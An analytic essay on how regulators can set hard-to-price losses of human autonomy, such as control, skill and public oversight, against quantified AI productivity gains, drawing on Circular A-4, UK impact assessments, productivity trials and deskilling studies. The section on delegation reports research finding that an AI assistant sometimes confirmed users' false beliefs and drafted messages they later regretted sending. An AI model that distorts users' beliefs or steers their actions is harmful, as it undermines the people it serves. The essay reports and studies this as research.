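# How regulators can weigh diffuse autonomy losses against measurable AI productivity gains

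## What is being weighed and how cost-benefit analysis works

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for judging a proposed rule. An official lists the rule's expected effects, values them in money where possible, and compares the total gains with the total losses. Governments publish the result as an impact assessment. The White House has required the analysis for most economically significant regulations since the early 1980s (Leiserson, *Reforming regulation*, 2026), and the UK and the EU have their own requirements.

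Cost-benefit analysis is awkward to apply to rules on artificial intelligence because one possible loss, autonomy, has no market price. Autonomy is a person's ability to make the decisions that shape their life, by their own judgement and with real control over the outcome. Society's gains from AI, by contrast, are largely saved time and money, which officials can add up.

### A rule on automated loans

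A regulator might consider whether to let applicants for personal loans refuse a lender's automated decision and have a loan officer decide instead. (EU data protection law already gives people a qualified right of this sort.) If the country's lenders receive 20 million applications a year, one applicant in ten would use the right, and a loan officer's review costs $60 more than the model's, the right would lead to two million human reviews a year at an added cost of $120 million. These figures are invented, but an analyst would look for exactly this type of figure.

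Some of the value on the other side of the comparison is also financial. A loan officer may notice that the model misread an irregular income and approve a sound borrower. Loan officers also make mistakes, so the net financial effect could be negative. The rest of the value is the control that applicants have. Two million people a year put their case to somebody who can change the answer, and the other 18 million know that they could have done so. The analyst has no price to look up for either benefit, and will probably describe them in a paragraph beneath a table that contains the $120 million.

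### Three kinds of autonomy loss

The obvious loss in the loan case is control over decisions about oneself. An applicant whom the model rejects and who can't appeal to anyone loses some of this control even if the rejection was correct, so making the model more accurate would not prevent the loss.

People can also lose the skill and judgement they need to decide. Loan officers who spend five years approving a model's output may no longer be able to assess a file unaided. Borrowers who let an AI assistant choose their loans may never learn what a fair interest rate looks like. A legal right to refuse automation does little to prevent this loss, and in the worst case an applicant who asks for a human decision gets one from a person who can no longer make it well.

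People also have joint control over their institutions through elections, boards, supervisors, courts and the press. If most lenders bought their scoring models from two or three vendors, and neither bank managers nor banking supervisors could explain or change the criteria, the public would lose much of its say over who gets credit. Giving every applicant a right to human review would not restore that say, because each review settles one application and leaves the lending system unchanged.

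An assessment that covers only the right to refuse will therefore miss much of the autonomy loss. Each kind of loss affects different people (applicants, staff, the public) and calls for a different remedy. A regulator worried about skill might require lenders to have people make some share of decisions, and one worried about joint control might demand that supervisors get access to the models.

Many of these losses are diffuse: they are small for each person or decision but fall on very many of them. For example, 20 million applicants a year lose a conversation with a loan officer that might not have helped any one of them. Some losses are also gradual. A bank may automate credit-card limits one year, small loans the next and mortgages some years later, and each change looks minor compared with the year before. Skill also tends to be lost gradually, so nobody can name the date when loan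 officers stopped being able to do the job.

Neither feature is universal. A family that loses a house after an automated refusal it could not contest suffers a large harm on a particular day. Losses of joint control may also appear only in the aggregate. The first bank to adopt a vendor's model barely reduces the public's control over lending, but by the time the fortieth adopts it, the public may have lost that control. Forty separate assessments could each correctly show a negligible loss.

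### The steps of an impact assessment

American federal agencies use Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the agencies' analyses. OMB issued a version of the Circular in 2003 and revised it in 2023, but withdrew the revision and returned to the 2003 version in 2025. The steps of the analysis are much the same in both versions.

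An agency first explains why a rule is needed. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, points out in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that under the 2003 text the agency should discuss the market failure that justifies regulating. A market failure is a reason why free exchange leaves people worse off than they need be. Here it might be that applicants cannot see how the model evaluates them. But in 2003 OMB also accepted other grounds, including protecting privacy and permitting more personal freedom, so a regulator can defend autonomy without presenting its loss as a failure of the credit market.

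The **baseline** is the analyst's forecast of what would happen without the rule, not a description of the present. If lenders would automate nearly every decision within five years, the rule preserves more control and forgoes more savings than a comparison with today would suggest. If lenders would keep human review because customers insist on it, the rule has little effect on either. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, note that OMB's 2023 revision stressed how changing future conditions could alter the estimates. The forecast is unusually hard to make for AI, and an error in it changes the estimates of both control preserved and savings forgone.

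Next, the analyst lists the **effects**, meaning everything that would differ from the baseline: staff time, delays, mistaken refusals, control, and skills. For a rule that restricts AI, the forgone productivity is a cost and the protected autonomy is a benefit. Analysts can easily count the productivity twice. The hours that loan officers must spend on reviews are the efficiency gain that lenders give up, so an assessment that includes $120 million of review costs and another $120 million of lost efficiency counts the same hours twice.

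Transfers, payments in which one party gains exactly what another loses, cancel out in a cost-benefit analysis. If a loan officer grants a lower interest rate than the model would have, the borrower's gain offsets the lender's loss. Leiserson objects to this convention for tax rules and benefit programmes, whose purpose is to move money between people. It is less of a problem for loans, but it means a regulator can't defend the right to human review by arguing that borrowers would get cheaper credit.

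The period an analysis covers also matters. Febrizio and colleagues report that in 2023 OMB told agencies to start with the year in which a rule begins to have effects and continue long enough to capture all its costs and benefits. A three-year assessment of the loan rule would include three years of reviewers' wages but hardly any of the decline in skill that the rule might prevent.

Analysts use market prices where they exist, such as the wages of loan officers. Where there is no market, economists estimate willingness to pay, the most a person would give to obtain something, or willingness to accept, the least they would take to give it up. They have done this for clean air and for small reductions in the risk of death. Silverman (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, observes that industry's costs are fairly simple to measure, since firms buy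 what they need to comply at market prices, while many benefits of regulation are not bought or sold. He thinks the method has favoured industry as a result, though he grants that analysts have also used it to support protective rules.

Silverman's deeper objection is to the assumption that people have fixed preferences that economists can discover. He argues that institutions, including markets, shape what people want. He would drop the method, but his point matters for autonomy even if one would keep it. People who have dealt only with automated lenders might offer to pay very little for a human decision, partly because of the loss of autonomy that the analyst is trying to value.

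**Discounting.** The analyst then reduces future costs and benefits by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, to make them comparable with present ones. Cordes traces the American default from 10 percent in OMB's first guidelines to 7 percent in 1992, with lower rates acceptable in some cases. The 2003 Circular kept the 7 percent default, with 3 percent as an alternative, and OMB's 2023 revision lowered the default to 2 percent. The UK government recommends 3.5 percent. The choice of rate makes a large difference for slow losses, since a dollar of harm twenty years away counts for about 26 cents today at 7 percent and about 67 cents at 2 percent.

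**Comparison of alternatives.** Finally, the agency compares several designs with the baseline. The loan regulator could give every applicant the right to refuse an automated decision, allow appeals only after a loan is denied, or merely require lenders to tell applicants that a model decided. For each design, the analyst subtracts costs from benefits to get the net benefit. Cordes explains that a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it, unless the agency adds weights for different groups. He would rather show the distribution of gains and losses in a separate table.

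A missing price does the most harm at this last step. Suppose the full right costs $120 million a year, the appeal $30 million and the notice $2 million, and the analyst has put no price on the autonomy they protect. Leaving aside the benefit of correcting mistaken refusals, the net benefits are minus $120 million, minus $30 million and minus $2 million, and doing nothing scores zero. The options therefore rank in reverse order of how much they protect autonomy, even though no evidence about autonomy went into the ranking. An official who knows this can still choose the full right, but has to justify going against the ranking.

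Experiments could reduce some of the uncertainty. Febrizio and colleagues note that the 2023 revision added a passage encouraging agencies with the time and money to run pilot projects on competing designs. A pilot with a few lenders would show within months how many applicants ask for a person, but it would show much less about skills that fade over a decade.

### When a regulator repeals a rule

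Once the loan rule is in force it becomes part of the baseline, and a proposal to repeal it turns every sign around.

| Effect | Adopting the rule | Repealing the rule | Ready price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers' time | Cost | Benefit (saving) | Yes, wages |
| Applicants' control over the decision | Benefit | Cost | No |
| Loan officers' skill in judging files | Benefit | Cost | Hardly |
| Public control over lending, if the rule affects it | Benefit | Cost | No |

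The amounts should be roughly the same for repeal as for adoption, apart from money that lenders have already spent and cannot recover. But the unpriced benefits of adopting the rule become unpriced costs of repealing it. Leaving autonomy out of the total makes less protection look better in both cases, because it understates the benefits of adoption and the costs of repeal.

This seems to happen in practice. In *Regulatory Blind Spots*, the law professor Dan Farber (2026) argues that agencies under President Trump seem to overlook key benefits of the regulations they are rolling back. Leiserson describes a tax case in which the US Treasury announced measures in 2024 against a tax-avoidance strategy used by certain large partnerships, and estimated that they would raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one part of these measures, its analysis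 included only one economic effect, a $163 million saving in compliance costs. The two sums are not directly comparable because the larger one covers the whole initiative, and the analysis left out the revenue because it was a transfer, not because nobody could price it. Even so, the case shows how a repeal can proceed on an analysis that fully counts what firms save but omits what the original rule was meant to achieve.

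Federal policy now adds pressure in the same direction. In January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one they propose. For the 2025 fiscal year the combined incremental cost of all new regulations, repeals included, had to be "significantly less than zero", and for later years OMB's director sets each agency an allowance. This budget counts costs and savings but does not limit the benefits an agency may give up. Repealing the loan rule would give its agency $120 million to offset the costs of other rules, and the applicants' loss of control would not reduce that amount. The ordinary cost-benefit requirement still applies, so the loss ought to appear somewhere in the agency's analysis.

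### Official guidance on effects without a price

Ronald Reagan's 1981 executive order barred agencies from regulating unless the benefits outweighed the costs. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with *Executive Order 12866*, which softened the test. Under the new order, as quoted in OMB's 2023 *Circular A-4*, agencies must make "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs", while recognising that some costs and benefits are difficult to quantify. A benefit can justify a cost even if the two are not expressed in the same unit. Clinton's definition of costs and benefits also includes qualitative ones that are essential to consider. But he still told agencies to choose the approach that maximises net benefits, which requires judgement when some of the costs or benefits have not been measured.

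The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13563* (2011) went a little further. It permits agencies to consider values that are "difficult or impossible to quantify", including equity, fairness and human dignity (quoted in the environmental magazine Grist, 2011). Dignity is the closest of these to autonomy, and a regulator could reasonably cite it to support the right to have a person decide. But the order doesn't require this. An agency may discuss dignity in words, or leave it out without breaching the order.

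In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies to quantify what they can, describe the rest, and identify which unquantified effects are important enough to bear on the decision. If such effects are likely to matter, the agency should also do a breakeven analysis, which calculates how large the unquantified effect would have to be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. Under that guidance, a single paragraph about autonomy at the end of an assessment is poor work, though the practice is common in other fields.

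In its November 2023 revision of the Circular, OMB asked agencies to put the discussion and summary table of important unpriced effects "prominently" in the analysis, where policymakers and the public would see them. Febrizio and colleagues also found that OMB kept a warning that incomplete monetised analyses could give an inadequate summary of which option is best, but cut a stronger line from the draft that called reliance on them potentially misleading. Silverman considers the revision incoherent because OMB endorsed pricing clean air, the preservation of nature and the risk of death, but treated dignity and civil rights as impossible for agencies to price, without giving a principle for separating the two groups. An official assessing a loss of autonomy could not have told from the text which group it belonged to.

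The revision did not last long enough for anyone to settle the question. It replaced the 2003 version, as OMB (2023) announced, and applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. On 31 January 2025, in the same order that set the ten-for-one requirement, Trump told OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text, and OMB did so in February. He also revoked the Biden order that had led to the revision, according to *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. Cordes, writing in February 2026, treats the 2003 Circular as the one in force and thinks it is still useful but too narrow.

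Clinton's order remains the foundation, though Trump amended it in February 2025 to bring independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, under White House review. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), the official list of pending rules for 19 July, still uses the order's test of economic significance. A rule meets the test if it has an annual effect of $100 million or more, or materially harms any of several things, including productivity, competition and jobs but not autonomy or dignity. The loan rule would qualify on its $120 million alone. A rule whose only large effect was on people's control over their decisions could qualify only as a material harm to "communities", if at all.

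At the end of 2026, an American regulator may count human dignity and is instructed to describe effects that have no price. The instruction to put that description where people will read it no longer applies, and neither does the 2 percent discount rate.

British and European officials follow a similar rule but have some different tools. HM Treasury, in its Green Book on appraisal, has long asked analysts to value social effects in money where they can and to record and present those they cannot. The European Commission gives its staff comparable advice in the Better Regulation Toolbox. The July 2023 edition also includes multi-criteria analysis, in which officials score options on several criteria and combine the scores with explicit weights, and a separate tool for fundamental rights. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a measure may limit most rights only if the limit is necessary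 and proportionate, and that test does not depend on the sum of costs and benefits. A Commission official assessing automated lending therefore has to ask whether a proposal respects applicants' rights even if nobody has put a figure on their control. The test suits an applicant's claim to contest a decision far better than it suits the slow loss of skill among loan officers, because no one in particular has a right to have that skill preserved.

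## How AI productivity gains become numbers

The $120 million in the loan example came from multiplying two million reviews by $60. Analysts calculate most productivity figures this way, by estimating how much working time a change saves or adds and multiplying it by the hourly cost of that work. The multiplication is easy to check, but the number of hours is much harder to establish, and estimates sometimes differ on whether AI saves any time at all.

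### From minutes to money

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removes a duty on police to record why they looked up personal data in an automated system. In the impact assessment published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), Home Office analysts estimated that police use such systems 67.25 million times a year, that writing each justification takes 80 seconds, and that an hour of a constable's time costs £28.65. Multiplied together, these figures value the time saved at £42.8 million a year, or £368.5 million over ten years after discounting.

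The inputs were rough. London's Metropolitan Police had supplied one year of counts for four of its roughly 600 systems, and the analysts tripled the total to represent all forces. Their estimates range from £8.6 million a year, if administrative staff take 40 seconds and there are fewer look-ups, to £142.1 million, if sergeants take two minutes and there are more look-ups. The analysts did not estimate the monetary value of the record in deterring misuse. The Home Office thought this value was small, because an officer misusing the system would probably invent a reason.

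Analysts normally value a saved hour of work at its full labour cost, because the employer saves costs such as pension contributions as well as the wage. The Home Office added 22 percent to the wage for the administrative staff.

For an AI tool, the analyst must also subtract what the tool costs and the time people spend checking it. Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that would stop lenders from using an AI assistant to prepare loan files. The country has 50,000 loan officers, who work 46 weeks a year at a labour cost of $50 an hour. The assistant saves each of them three hours a week, before one hour a week of checking its output. A licence costs $400 a year and each officer needs ten hours of training. (These inputs are invented.)

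| Step | Calculation | First-year value |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 3 hours × 46 weeks × 50,000 officers × $50 | $345 million |
| Checking | 1 hour × 46 weeks × 50,000 officers × $50 | −$115 million |
| Licences | 50,000 officers × $400 | −$20 million |
| Training | 10 hours × 50,000 officers × $50 | −$25 million |
| Net gain | | $185 million |

The net gain depends heavily on the hours saved, because the costs stay the same. If officers save only an hour and a half a week, it drops to $12.5 million. At an hour and a quarter, lenders lose money in the first year.

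An analyst who values saved time at its labour cost also assumes that staff fill that time with work worth about what they are paid. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) calculated that a mid-level official would cover the licence for Microsoft's office assistant by moving about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value tasks. That calculation includes only the licence cost, and the evaluation did not measure how much time the 218 participants saved.

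### What controlled trials found

The most direct way to measure hours saved is a randomised trial, and researchers have run several with software developers. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 96 Google engineers were given a complex task. It estimates that AI features cut the time they spent on it by about 21 percent, with a wide confidence interval.

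In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result. They recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists who saw the design predicted a 39 percent cut.

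For an impact assessment, the developers' mistake matters more than the slowdown. They misjudged AI's effect on work they had just finished by almost 40 percentage points, so an analyst who relied on their estimates would have recorded a productivity gain where the trial measured a loss. The trial measured the slowdown in 16 people using early-2025 tools, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying it to other settings or later models.

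Later results look better for AI, but they are hard to interpret. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a larger experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 newcomers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have saved either group any time.

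METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged participation. Participants who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. If tools keep improving, even fewer people will agree to work without them, and analysts may have less trial evidence than they had in 2025.

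Data from ordinary work avoid that problem but lack a comparison group. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the firm Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than the gains. These are growth rates, and incidents may have been rare to begin with, so they don't prove that the gains disappeared. They suggest, however, that one hour a week for checking could be too little.

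Output counts also need to be converted into estimates of productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even on his estimate, the gain in research could be much smaller than the eightfold rise in code.

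### What users report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and reach more occupations. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. At $60 an hour over 46 weeks, the saved time would be worth about $19,000 a year per scientist. But the hours are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI models, led the study. The scientists also said they spent most of the saved time on more research, so the saving would not lower their employers' wage bills.

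It is unclear how much checking time the respondents had already deducted. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), scientists lose part of their gains to checking the AI's work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 academic scientists for OpenAI. The scientists followed up on AI output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. Without knowing whether a figure already excludes checking time, an analyst could understate the gain by deducting that time twice or overstate it by not deducting it at all.

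Time saved may also be a poor measure of value. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. It would have taken much longer to build by hand, but it isn't very important to the project, and the researcher might not have built it without AI. An analyst who multiplies the avoided hours by a wage would value the dashboard at more than anyone would have paid for it. Epoch AI likewise treats its estimates of the time engineers save on code as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would build less or build differently.

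Even the value figures may be too high. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also be unusual.

### National productivity figures

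If AI saved a lot of labour across the economy, output per hour should eventually rise faster. In the third quarter of 2026, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in US nonfarm businesses, according to the preliminary official estimate in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over the whole year was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. On 8 December, the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised the quarterly rate to 4.9 percent and the yearly figure to 2.4 percent.

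An AI effect of 0.3 percentage points could therefore appear or vanish when the statistic is revised. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics had already raised its estimate of average growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, partly because it had overestimated how many hours people worked. That average is now 2.3 percent, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

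These figures don't isolate AI's contribution, because they also reflect new equipment, shifts between industries and many other factors. They make it unlikely that AI has already doubled the typical American worker's output, but they are consistent with large gains among programmers and scientists, who are a small part of the workforce.

### From a reported gain to a social gain

Cost-benefit analysis measures the gain to society as a whole, which can differ considerably from the total gains that users and firms report. One reason is that faster work often has to wait for slower work. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not yet do well. AI may save a scientist some hours in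 forming a hypothesis, but if the hypothesis then waits three years for a laboratory, it doesn't lead to a treatment in that time. Much of that gain could still arrive later if laboratories expand.

Individuals can also save time without their teams delivering work sooner. In the Australian Treasury trial, 49 percent of surveyed users agreed that Copilot made them faster, but 80 percent of the managers who responded saw no effect on how promptly their teams delivered work. In a wider trial across the Australian government, users could save up to an hour a day, according to The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results*. Multiplying that hour by the number of public servants would give a large total, but the Treasury managers' answers are a reason to doubt that the public would receive services worth that much.

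Some of a firm's gains from AI come from its rivals. If a lender uses AI to approve loans in minutes and wins customers from a slower bank, most of its extra revenue is a transfer from that bank. Society gains only the customers' shorter wait and any fall in the cost of making a loan. Similarly, AI might help every scientist write more grant applications, but if the funder's budget is fixed, scientists as a group receive no more money and reviewers have more to read.

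The value of an AI tool can be higher or lower than its time savings suggest, because it can also change the quality of the work. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so the hours spent on two tasks did not always produce equivalent work. Among Copilot users at the Australian Treasury, 39 percent thought it improved the quality of their work and 25 percent disagreed. An assistant that processes loan files could be worth more than the time it saves if it catches errors, but could cause a net loss if it adds them.

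Who receives the gain does not change the net benefit, but it affects whether people will think a rule is fair. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, US output per hour rose 2.4 percent, while real hourly pay rose 0.7 percent. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent. The Bureau does not attribute any of these changes to AI. But if the gains from the loan assistant followed the same pattern, lenders' owners would receive much of the $185 million, while any loss of control would fall on applicants and staff.

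### Innovation that a rule prevents

Most of these corrections reduce the reported gain, but an analyst can also miss benefits. The time-saving calculation starts from work that people already do, so it leaves out the value of a medicine or service that doesn't exist yet. If a rule delays such a product by two years, the calculation doesn't count what people lose by waiting.

Officials often describe this loss without putting a figure on it. In its draft assessment *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, argues that unclear rules can delay or deter the use of automated decisions. It cites a survey in which 34 percent of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as a main barrier to adopting AI, but it does not estimate the value of the innovation lost. It does report that the UK's welfare department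 hopes to save £1.6 billion by 2030–31 by using algorithms to detect benefit fraud. Much of that money is arguably a transfer from claimants to taxpayers, so the effect measured in pounds may not be the one that matters most to society. The ICO's argument also supports some regulation, since clear guidance could encourage cautious firms to adopt the technology.

In its assessment of the data law, DSIT put no monetary value on the benefits of new schemes for sharing customer data, or on the benefits for privacy, trust and individual data rights. Its best estimate of the law's net benefit, £10.6 billion over ten years, excludes all of these benefits. A regulator therefore can't assume that everything left out of the total favours protecting autonomy. Firms have an interest in warning of lost innovation, and nobody can observe a product that was never made. A regulator should therefore ask which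 product a rule would delay, for how long, and who would have used it.

The estimates also go out of date quickly. METR's median respondent put the value gain from AI at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. These figures are opinions, but a regulator writing a rule in 2027 has to forecast what the tools of 2030 will do, and the 2025 trial is a poor guide to that. In the loan example, the wages and licence fee are firm figures, but the hours saved are uncertain. If later assistants saved five hours a week, with the other inputs unchanged, the net gain would be $415 million. An honest entry for the assistant would give a range from about $12 million to more than $400 million and state the hours assumed for each end.

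## What the evidence of autonomy loss shows

Autonomy has no common unit like the hours analysts use to value AI's productivity gains, so researchers have measured particular signs of its loss, such as how often people hand a personal decision to an assistant or how well doctors perform when their AI software is off. The evidence is strongest for loss of skill and weaker for loss of control over one's own decisions. For loss of shared control over institutions, the evidence is largely a chain of reasoning.

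### Control over decisions about oneself

When an institution makes decisions about people, much of the evidence of lost autonomy is in its own records. A lender could report how many applications its model decided without human involvement, how many applicants asked for a loan officer, and how often the officer changed the result. The last figure is the most useful, because a review that always confirms the model's decision gives the applicant little control. But officers may also change few results because the model makes few mistakes.

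Medical experiments suggest a way to tell these explanations apart. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, reports that people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another trial, a model's bad advice misled physicians who had training in AI. A loan officer who sees the model's score before reading the file may defer to it in the same way. A regulator could have lenders add a few files with deliberately wrong scores and record how many of those scores the officers catch.

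People also give up control when they let an AI assistant decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. Both lead authors work at Anthropic. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the team mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for beliefs, value judgements and actions separately. For actions, asking whether to send a message now is mild, while handing over many decisions in several areas of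 life is severe.

Severe ratings were rare. The most common kind, a potential to distort the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have some 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe ratings appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those about health. The rate was below 1 percent in software development, which made up around 40 percent of all use, so an average over all conversations obscures the higher rates in personal topics.

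A few conversations showed actual harm. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it and that the words weren't theirs. The team found signs of this kind of harm in 0.018 percent of conversations, which they consider a lower bound because people who regret following an assistant's advice don't usually return to say so.

The study has no comparison group, so nobody knows how often the same users would have let a friend or a horoscope settle the question. The ratings may also be less reliable than they look. The model's rating fell within one severity level of a human's in over 95 percent of test cases, but measuring events this rare requires more precision. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe cases of distorted belief. The study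 also undercounts in one respect, because its filter discarded roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations.

It is also unclear whether the problem is growing. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, the share rated moderate or severe rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people who send feedback may have changed over that year.

### When people choose to delegate

Some of what Sharma and colleagues counted may not be a loss. A person who asks Claude to write a difficult message has chosen to do so, much as they might choose to hire an accountant. A regulator who records that choice as a harm replaces the user's idea of a good life with its own. Users seem to agree with this objection, since they gave conversations rated moderate or severe more approval than the average conversation.

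Delegating can also bring better results. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Sánchez's review, physicians with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and physicians without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent, so a patient could reasonably prefer its opinion.

Sharma and colleagues accept part of the objection. They do not count deference as disempowerment in itself, and they see no loss when somebody with GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. They care whether the person ends up with false beliefs or acts against their own values. Users' approval is poor evidence on that point, because most of those who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed went on believing them.

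But a regulator could use this reply to justify restricting any popular product. If neither approval nor a lack of regret shows that a choice was the user's own, then nothing a user does could count against a finding of harm.

The circumstances of a choice are better evidence of autonomy loss than the user's feelings about it. A borrower who picks an assistant to compare loans, understands roughly what it does and can ignore its advice still has real control over the outcome. An applicant who can get credit only through a lender's model never chose to delegate anything, and neither did a loan officer whose employer installed the model.

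*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which participants requested AI help more often when access cost them less. A designer who removes a step from requesting help may therefore increase delegation without changing what people value. The delegation is still voluntary, just as buying more bread when its price falls is voluntary. But frequent delegation is weak evidence that people place little value on making decisions themselves. Experiments on what people would pay to keep control address that question more directly.

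A regulator could reasonably count delegation in full as a loss of autonomy when it is imposed on users. When users choose to delegate, it could count a loss only if there is separate evidence of harm, such as users saying six months later that they would not do it again.

### Skill and judgement

The most direct test for a lost skill is to take the tool away and see how well people perform without it. Colonoscopy suits this test unusually well because AI software can now mark suspected growths on the screen, and hospitals already measure how well doctors find them. The doctors, called endoscopists, inspect the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge them by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

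*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, when they worked with AI on some days but not others, the rate on days without it was 22.4 percent. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The software switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors had not chosen to rely on it.

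It is hard to be sure that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. That freed capacity for other patients, and the number of examinations at the four centres nearly doubled. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that differed between the two groups.

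Another of their results can support either reading. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, below the 28.4 percent they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit because they compared it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

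A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimetres or more.

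| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. The less experienced doctors did find more polyps while they had the software.

The two studies do not contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think that any loss may fade once the software is gone. If so, doctors could recover the skill, which matters to a regulator worried about permanent harm. But hospitals seldom remove a tool that works, and patients who arrive when the system is down will see a doctor who, like the Polish doctors, still uses AI on other days.

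The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. Several of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and they had over a year of extra practice by then, which could have masked a loss.

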